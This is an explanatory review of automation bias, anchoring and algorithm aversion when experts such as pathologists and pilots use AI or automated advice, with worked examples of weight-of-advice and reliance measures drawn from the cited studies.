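# Automation bias and anchoring when experts evaluate AI output

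## What automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion are

Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion affect how people use advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to information seen earlier, such as an AI's estimate. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative. All three arise with decision support, where a system offers a recommendation, score or draft and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists, teachers and military analysts increasingly work this way.

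Pathologists, for example, sometimes estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to do this for 20 images of stained tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Suppose an expert thinks an image shows 40% tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 60%. The expert can stay at 40, switch to 60 or settle somewhere between. Either estimate could be more accurate, and the expert can judge only from the tissue and some sense of the system's record.

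### The four possible outcomes

Where the answer is a plain yes or no, the advice is either right or wrong, and the expert either accepts or rejects it.

| | Expert accepts the advice | Expert rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct reliance on oneself |

The two errors are over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. An expert who accepts all advice, or rejects all of it, avoids one of the two errors without judging the advice.

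Some researchers also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which over-reliance occurs only when someone starts with the correct answer, receives wrong advice and changes their mind. Medical researchers call this a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% among their pathology experts, even though the AI improved the group's overall performance. This stricter definition makes it clear that the advice caused the error, but it excludes experts who accepted a wrong answer without first forming a view.

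A third version compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classes advice as better than, similar to or worse than that answer, so some outcomes are harmless whether or not the person follows the advice. This suits tasks like the tumour estimate, where hardly any figure is exactly right and what matters in practice is which one is closer.

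These all describe outcomes, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that help produce them. A radiologist who studies a scan carefully, agrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong has over-relied by the table's definition, but that one case is not evidence of automation bias, because the radiologist did check the scan.

### Automation bias and the cockpit research

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka named the phenomenon in 1996. They described it as a mental shortcut in which people rely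 on the machine's prompts instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves.

Research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make more omission errors with an automated aid than without one. The participants were 80 undergraduates, so the results concern lay people, not pilots.

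*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design in detail. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took up most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over eight trials, the aid gave correct instructions for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

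| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row gives the important comparison for omission errors. Both groups faced the same six events, and the students without an aid noticed nearly all of them, so the events were not especially hard to spot. The scoring was generous, since pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. No such comparison is possible for commission errors, because a person without an aid has no instruction to obey. The 65% is a base rate, and it was not spread evenly across the aided students, about 23% of whom followed all six wrong instructions.

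Across all 100 events, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than students without it. The published abstract emphasises that the unaided students did better, which was true of the events where the aid failed. The experiment therefore shows that a good but imperfect aid can reduce errors overall while causing new ones. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on which errors do more harm.

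The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but they estimated about 82% for each, so their errors didn't come simply from believing it was infallible. Skitka found that the errors were more common among students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Professionals showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such test, on a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut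 down an engine when the alerting system displayed a false fire message. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

People can commit an error like this in two ways, which Jovchevski and colleagues argue differ morally. In weak automation bias, the person never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, which is a kind of negligence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about that evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating it as the higher authority. Shutting down an engine or pressing a button looks the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting commission errors.

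### Misuse, disuse and algorithm aversion

Research on automation has long covered people trusting machines too little as well as too much. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, from the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, separated misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is underusing it. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it will sound about 11 times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who start to ignore the alarm are responding to real experience, but they will eventually ignore it when there is a fault.

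Algorithm aversion is a newer term for largely the same behaviour as disuse. Researchers adopted it after experiments in 2015 in which people abandoned an algorithm once they had seen it err, although it still outperformed human judgement. Disuse is broader because it covers any underused automation, including an autopilot that a pilot leaves switched off, whereas algorithm aversion concerns advice and forecasts. People may also reject advice for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists confidence in one's own ability to decide as one of these reasons.

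### Anchoring

The concept of anchoring comes from separate research on how people estimate quantities, and the original experiments involved no machine advice. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and that they usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10, and 45 when it gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

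People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but by far too little. An expert using an AI can therefore anchor on the AI's estimate or on their own. The AI's 60% may pull the pathologist's estimate up, but the pathologist's own 40% may also keep it too low when the AI is right.

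Unlike the number on the wheel, which carries no information about African countries and should be ignored, the AI's estimate carries information about the tissue, so a sensible person should move towards it to some extent. How far depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they are equally accurate, neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate is then the average, 50%, which halves the expected squared error. If the AI is more accurate than the pathologist, the best estimate is closer to 60%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, averaging reduces the error less.

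Rosbach and colleagues give the same benchmark: it is generally rational to move about halfway toward well-intentioned, independent advice (the share of the distance moved is called the weight of advice). In their experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, but an influence of that size is close to the benchmark. Showing that it is a bias also requires knowing how accurate the AI was compared with the experts, and whether the experts moved just as readily toward its estimate when that estimate was poor.

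### How the three can occur together

The same person can trust a machine both too much and too little. Students in the 1999 experiment underrated their aid, yet followed most of its wrong instructions in the same session.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes opposite errors in two sets of experiments, again with students, that used very similar tasks. Participants saw slides of terrain for about three-quarters of a second and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment they saw a computer's verdict before giving their own, and they erred more often when the computer was wrong (0.27) than when it was right (0.13). In the other set they answered first and later chose whether their own answers or the computer's would determine a small reward. Of those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% still chose their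 own. Because one result is an error rate and the other a choice about payment, the contrast only suggests that circumstances can push similar people towards misuse or disuse.

One pathologist could show all three tendencies in a single day, because each concerns a different part of the work. Automation bias is a failure to check, so the pathologist might accept a wrong but plausible figure while hurrying through a backlog in the morning. Anchoring affects the final estimate, and can do so even when the pathologist examines the tissue with care. Algorithm aversion is a judgement about the source, so the pathologist might dismiss a correct figure in the afternoon after seeing the AI make an obvious mistake at midday.

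### Why following advice is not in itself a bias

Dzindolet and colleagues assume that a rational person relies on an aid whenever doing so gives the best expected result, even though this sometimes means following wrong advice. Someone who always accepts the verdict of a computer that is right about 90% of the slides will err on every slide where the computer errs and on no others. This is a very good policy if their own eyes would have been right only 70% of the time, even though it looks like pure misuse. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 therefore cannot establish a bias by itself, since anyone who uses a helpful aid will do worse when it fails.

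Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had evidence against the automated advice. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. Their definition also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload, because they think a person in that position had no fair chance to check. Experiments tend to use a broader definition and count such errors regardless of the pressure on participants.

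The cockpit experiments easily meet the stricter standard because the gauges were accurate and in plain view, and the students knew both facts. A pathologist examining ambiguous tissue has no such gauge. The contrary evidence is often the pathologist's own uncertain reading of the image, and it may be reasonable to abandon that reading when a generally accurate system disagrees.

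## How over-reliance and anchoring are measured

Researchers can't tell from an expert's final answer alone whether AI advice changed it. For example, two radiologists might both report a fracture that an AI wrongly flagged, even though the AI misled only one of them. That radiologist saw nothing wrong with the bone until the AI's verdict appeared, while the other had already made the same mistake alone.

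Most experiments ask for two judgements. The participant answers alone, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists developed this judge-advisor design to study advice between people, and Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that research on AI needs it too. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a person recognised good advice or already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 recorded a first answer. Twenty of the 22 also relied on lay participants, so researchers have tested these measures far more on lay people than on professionals.

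### Measuring a single estimate

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The true figure is 22%. The laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, which helps doctors choose a treatment.

The weight of advice measures how far the pathologist moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

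A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Here the pathologist moved halfway toward the advice, and the error grew from 2 points to 8.

The move also changed the decision. The first estimate correctly put the sample below the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the final one wrongly put it above. This is a negative consultation, and it could lead the laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation. If the true figure had been 32%, the same move would have cut the error from 12 points to 2 and corrected the decision, making it a positive consultation. The weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases because it measures the AI's influence regardless of the true figure.

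The ratio is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 39%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 42% has a weight of 3, and if the advice equals the first estimate, the ratio is undefined. Researchers often drop such cases or limit the weight to between 0 and 1, which can change the result. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a model fitted to all the answers together gave a weight of 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert. Averaging the individual ratios, after dropping cases where the advice was close to the first estimate and capping the rest, gave 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert.

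Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

It also gives 0.5 in the example, but it ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist had moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, the score would be 0.25, the same as for a move towards it from 20% to 25%.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning from earlier research that an average weight may suggest that everyone compromises when people are using a mixture of strategies. If half the experts ignore the advice and half adopt it outright, the average weight is 0.5 even though nobody compromised.

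Researchers use the word "anchoring" for opposite results. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describe anchoring as a reason people stay too close to their own first estimate, which produces a low weight of advice. Rosbach and colleagues use the word to mean anchoring on the AI, which produces a high weight of advice.

### Measuring yes-or-no decisions

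For decisions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

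| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Effect on the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Raises relative AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Lowers relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Raises relative self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Lowers relative self-reliance (a negative consultation) |

Cases in which the AI agrees with a person's first answer don't count, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This leaves out one kind of harm, since an AI that agrees with an expert's wrong answer can remove doubts that might have led the expert to look again.

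The two measures are most informative together, as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows. They asked 200 lay participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Participants who saw no explanation of the advice kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance) and switched to correct advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all and hardly able to tell good advice from bad, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who saw which words had influenced the AI switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a somewhat larger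 gap.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts this distinction into mathematical form with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they respond to either. Switching to correct advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the same as relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. If H is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's, then:

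final accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − H) × A × hit rate

The first term covers cases that both the person and the AI get right. The second covers correct answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice, and the third covers wrong answers that the advice corrects. The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. For the participants without explanations, who were right 55.5% of the time on their own, it predicts a final accuracy of 54.3%, compared with an actual figure of 53.9%.

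The formula also shows that when the AI is much more accurate than the person, following it more often raises accuracy even if the person can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. Switching to the AI's answer in a randomly chosen half of disagreements gives 75% accuracy, and switching every time gives 90%.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, warn against judging reliance by final accuracy, because the same gain can come from accepting more advice or from choosing better which advice to accept. In their experiment, 240 lay participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Showing participants that the two sources agreed made them follow the AI more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation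 Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Reporting only one of these results would have made the explanations look like a clear success or a clear failure.

### How much weight is rational

For numerical estimates, the best weight on advice depends on how accurate the expert and the AI are. The mathematics comes from economic forecasting, where, according to Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, Reid and Bates and Granger developed the first general models for combining forecasts in the late 1960s. Suppose that neither the expert nor the AI tends to estimate too high or too low. Let E be the variance of the expert's errors (their average squared size), A the variance of the AI's errors, and C their covariance, which is zero when the errors are unrelated. If the expert puts weight w on the advice,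 the expected squared error of the final estimate is:

(1 − w)² × E + w² × A + 2w(1 − w) × C

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (E − C) / (E + A − 2C)

If the expert's and the AI's errors are unrelated, the best weight is E / (E + A), the expert's error variance divided by the sum of the expert's and the AI's. This is one half when the two are equally accurate, so the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% may have followed the best possible policy, although it made that particular estimate worse. If the expert's errors are typically 12 points (a variance of 144) and the AI's are 6 points (a variance of 36), the best weight rises to 144/180, or 0.8.

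Experts and AI systems that examine the same image will probably share some errors, for example because unusual staining misleads both. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the expert's typical error is 12 points and the AI's is 6, the covariance is 36 and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 108/108, or 1. The expert should then adopt the AI's estimate, because their own reading adds nothing. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.5, but averaging reduces the expected squared error by a quarter, instead of by half as it would with uncorrelated errors.

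When two forecasts' errors tend to cancel out, combining them can be more accurate than using the better one alone. In a teaching example from The Economics Network, two forecasts have error variances of 2 and 12, and their errors have a correlation of −0.6. Giving the worse forecast a weight of 0.25 produces a combined forecast with an error variance of 0.77.

People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, most of them not from a particular profession. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. Pálfi and colleagues found that general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved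 about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate on average. Whether these figures are too high or too low depends on how good the advisor is. Moving 32% of the way is about right for an advisor whose error variance is twice one's own, but far too little for an excellent one.

A stricter benchmark accounts for what a person knows in each case. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 lay participants estimate the direction of moving dots, with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing accuracy and confidence. A statistical model calculated the best answer available on every trial from both judgements, each side's confidence and each side's past reliability. Participants gave better advisers more weight but still favoured their own judgement too much, which hurt their performance most when the adviser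 was good. Telling them how accurate they and the adviser were did not correct this. Measuring only whether advice improved people's first answers would have missed the loss, because their answers generally did improve.

### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues tested 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of staff; 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They assessed 20 images unaided and again with AI two weeks later, with a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The AI was a working cell-detection system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It also marked the cells it had found and showed examples to explain its reasoning, which may have made it more persuasive than a number alone.

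To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each aided estimate from the same expert's unaided estimate and the AI's estimate. Across all 560 aided assessments, the coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's unaided estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
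| Coefficient for the expert's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient for the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations, of 280 assessments | 19 | 19 |
| Average error in those negative consultations | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error significantly. Time pressure increased its influence, as measured by both the coefficients and the 0-to-1 reliance score, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made negative consultations more severe, but the errors varied so much within each group of 19 that the difference of about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

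More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, or 0.18 between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15, though only two participants had under five years. Each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, went with a reliance score 0.03 lower, a result on the edge of statistical significance. For confidence in the aided estimate, the score was 0.08 higher per point. The researchers suggest that feeling confident when using the AI may increase dependence on it, but people may equally feel more confident because they ended up close to the AI's answer.

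The appendix divides the assessments by the quality of the advice. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. At first sight, the experts distinguished good advice from bad fairly well, though they still moved somewhat towards the bad advice.

### How often the AI misled the experts

In 67 of the 560 assessments, an expert moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38. Dividing 38 by 560 gives the published automation bias rate of about 7%.

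Many of those 560 assessments could not have produced a negative consultation, because the AI was right or the expert's unaided answer was wrong. The rate per opportunity leaves these out. If there were 140 cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, the rate would be 38/140, or 27%. If there were only 80, it would be nearly 48%. Similarly, the 65% rate of following wrong instructions in the 1999 joystick experiment would fall to about 4% if calculated over all 100 events.

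The choice of denominator also makes it hard to compare studies. A rate calculated over all cases depends on how often the AI was wrong, so doctors who are equally likely to accept wrong advice would produce different rates with different systems. This complicates the comparison Rosbach and colleagues make when they note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% an earlier review found in other medical fields. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), a proposal for testing how people cope with unreliable AI, reports reliance ratios only for people who had at least one relevant opportunity. With 20 images each, some pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study may have had very few such opportunities.

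With 38 negative consultations and 29 positive ones, the experts also made nine more wrong threshold decisions after the advice than before it, even though their average error fell. This can happen because average error counts every point equally, while a decision changes only when an estimate crosses the threshold. For example, if advice moves one estimate from 80% to 70% when the truth is 60%, and another from 20% to 30% when the truth is 22%, the average error falls from 11 points to 9. The first estimate's improvement doesn't change the laboratory's decision, since 80% and 70% are both far above the threshold, but the second estimate's smaller increase in error reverses a correct decision.

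### Why a repeat reading without AI matters

The two-week gap reduced the chance that experts would remember the images. It also meant they made a fresh estimate in the second round, whereas in the usual design people revise an answer they have just given. Visual estimates vary between readings, so a pathologist who reads 20% one day might read 30% two weeks later without any help. If the AI's estimate happened to be 40%, this change would look like a weight of 0.5 and count as a negative consultation.

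The coefficients have the same problem. An expert's second reading will tend to resemble the AI's estimate even if the expert never sees it, because both reflect the tissue. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images, and the expert's two readings and the AI's estimate each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Predicting the second reading from the first reading and the AI's estimate would then give each a coefficient of about 0.42, even though the AI had no influence. In practice, a pathologist probably makes similar errors both times they read an image, which would raise the coefficient for their first reading and lower the AI's. The AI probably did influence the experts, but some unknown part of the 0.44 would have appeared without that influence.

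This also affects the more detailed results. If a countdown made unaided estimates less reliable, their coefficient would fall and the AI's would rise, even if experts relied on the AI no more than before. Experienced pathologists may have lower reliance scores partly because their readings are more consistent. The comparison of good and bad advice is also weaker evidence than it looks. Advice counted as good when the expert's unaided estimate was further from the truth than the AI's, so this group contains many unusually poor first readings. A second reading would tend to be closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate, even without advice.

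A control group that read the images twice without AI would show how much estimates change, and how often they cross the threshold, without advice. It would also help explain the gain in accuracy, some of which could come from practice because everyone did the unaided round first.

### What to compare the result with

Even a well-measured error rate means little without a comparison. Suppose experts get 35% of cases wrong when an AI gives them wrong advice, and researchers also know how the experts do on the same cases under three other conditions.

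| Condition | Error rate | Difference from 35% | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 15 points | The errors that wrong advice adds |
| Correct AI advice | 8% | 27 points | How much the result depends on the quality of the advice |
| The same wrong advice from a colleague | 33% | 2 points | The effect of the advice coming from a machine |

Comparing aided with unaided work shows whether the advice did harm, provided that the comparison uses the same kind of expert and the same cases. An AI may fail mostly on cases that are hard for everyone, in which case a general unaided baseline would lead evaluators to attribute to the AI errors that experts would have made anyway. Liu therefore measures people's accuracy before and after advice on the cases where the AI is wrong. In data on trip planning, people's performance with bad advice seemed to vary with task complexity,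 but much of that pattern disappeared once Liu accounted for their starting performance. The same measurements are needed where the AI is right. In one set of art judgements by non-experts, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

Comparing experts' performance with wrong and correct AI advice tests whether they notice when the AI fails. One trial did this by planting errors in the advice given to physicians. The difference includes both the harm of wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice, so it doesn't isolate the harm. In the table, the difference is 27 points because wrong advice adds 15 points of error and correct advice removes 12.

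Giving people identical advice and changing only whether it appears to come from an AI or a person tests whether they treat machines differently. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that the answer can depend on the task. AI advice influenced its lay participants more when they judged art, cities and census data, and human advice influenced them more when they judged sarcasm. A small difference, like the 2 points in the table, would suggest that experts are open to bad advice whatever its source. Rosbach and colleagues did not make this comparison. They compare their result with the roughly 30% that people typically move towards advice, but that figure comes from other people doing other tasks, so it can't show that pathologists would have given less weight to a colleague's estimate.

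## How seeing the AI's answer first changes a judgement

A pathologist who sees the AI's estimate before examining the tissue may give a final estimate closer to the AI's than one who examines the tissue first. Psychologists have three main explanations for this kind of effect. People may start from the AI's figure and stop adjusting too soon, look mainly for evidence that fits it, or treat it as useful information. In the last case, the effect is not a bias if they weigh the information correctly.

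### Stopping too soon

Later psychologists described Tversky and Kahneman's process of adjustment as a loop, in which a person asks whether the current value is plausible, moves it if it isn't, and asks again. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, express this as a formula. If each step changes the estimate by s points and takes p seconds, then after t seconds the person has moved:

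s × (t / p, rounded down)

This continues until the person takes a last step and stops.

Suppose a pathologist starts from the AI's estimate, adjusts it by 5 points every two seconds, and stops at the first plausible value, which here is anything from 30% to 40%. If the AI's estimate is 60%, the pathologist stops at 40% after eight seconds. If it is 10%, the pathologist stops at 30% after the same time. The pathologist's final estimates differ by 10 points for the same tissue. An interruption after four seconds would leave them at 50% and 20%, so this explanation predicts that the AI's answer has a stronger effect when people have less time.

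*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* proposes a related theory, in which it is sensible to stop adjusting away from an anchor early because each further adjustment takes time and effort. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when they were penalised for taking time and more when they were penalised for errors. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual anchoring experiments that the results may not be about anchoring.

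### Looking for evidence that fits

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that an anchor works by bringing particular knowledge to mind. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) develops this into the selective accessibility model. A pathologist who wonders whether an image could be 60% tumour tests the idea by looking for ways it might be true. Dense clusters of tumour cells stand out, and they still come to mind first when the pathologist gives an estimate. The pathologist may weigh this evidence correctly, but the evidence is one-sided.

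If the model is right, an anchor should bring matching examples to mind. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* tested this by asking people to name an example after comparing something with an anchor, and found no such effect. Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified. But these tests concern what people retrieve from memory. An expert using an AI usually has the evidence on a screen, and many systems mark suspicious areas, so the AI can influence where the expert looks without influencing memory.

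### Weighing the AI's answer as information

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put biased and unbiased judgement into one formula. For a question with two possible answers:

final odds = (odds from the case evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1 and the AI's errors are unrelated to whatever is misleading in the case, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1. Confirmation bias, or clinging to one's earlier belief, means γ is above 1, and selective use of evidence distorts α.

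Suppose a teacher with no prior leaning is predicting whether a student will pass a course. The student's record favours failing by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time, its answer favours passing by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Dividing 5.7 by 3 gives combined odds of about 1.9 to 1 in favour of passing, so the teacher should follow the AI. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, its answer favours passing by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of failing, and the teacher should reject the AI's answer.

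Now suppose the teacher knows that the AI is right 60% of the time but gives its answer too much weight, with a β of 3. The odds become 1.5³/3, or about 1.1 to 1 in favour of passing, so the teacher follows the AI because of this bias. Counting how often people agree with the AI can't distinguish this teacher from one who follows it because they wrongly believe it is 85% accurate.

### What would tell the explanations apart

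| | Stopping too soon | Looking for evidence that fits | Sensible weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time with the case | Weaker pull | No clear prediction | Weaker pull, if people learn more from the case |
| A number known to be random | Still has a pull | Still has a pull | No pull |
| Evidence that people notice | No particular pattern | Mostly evidence that fits the AI's answer | A balanced selection |
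| Same information in a different order | Different answer | Different answer | Same answer |

The wheel of fortune experiment shows that sensible weighing of evidence cannot explain all anchoring. An AI's answer is usually informative, so the best way to test whether people weigh it sensibly is to change when they see it. Multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order, so someone who weighs all the evidence correctly should reach the same answer whether they see the AI's prediction first or last.

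### Giving people more time

Rastogi and colleagues tested how time limits affected 47 lay participants' predictions of whether students would pass or fail. The participants practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more cases with the AI's prediction in view, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

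The researchers interpret this as people moving further from the anchor when they have time. We would expect the same result if people sensibly weighed the AI's prediction against their own evidence, because someone who spends longer on a student's record has better evidence against a wrong prediction.

A second experiment, with 479 lay participants, gave people more time on cases where the AI's confidence was low and less where it was high. Participants could also see three facts about each student that the AI lacked. The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

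| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, 25 seconds, with a label saying that its confidence was low | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. The label may have helped, but no group saw it without the changes in timing, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Where the AI had high confidence, people with only 10 seconds agreed with it less often (84%) than people with about 18 seconds (88%), the opposite of what the first experiment suggested. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the timing made the AI look unreliable, because participants had enough time to examine its answers closely only in the cases where it was weakest.

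People given the same 25 seconds did about 24 points worse when they could see the AI's wrong answer. This large effect isn't clearly a bias, because participants had been led to believe that the AI was 85% accurate when it was actually 60% accurate. Given that belief, following it was often reasonable.

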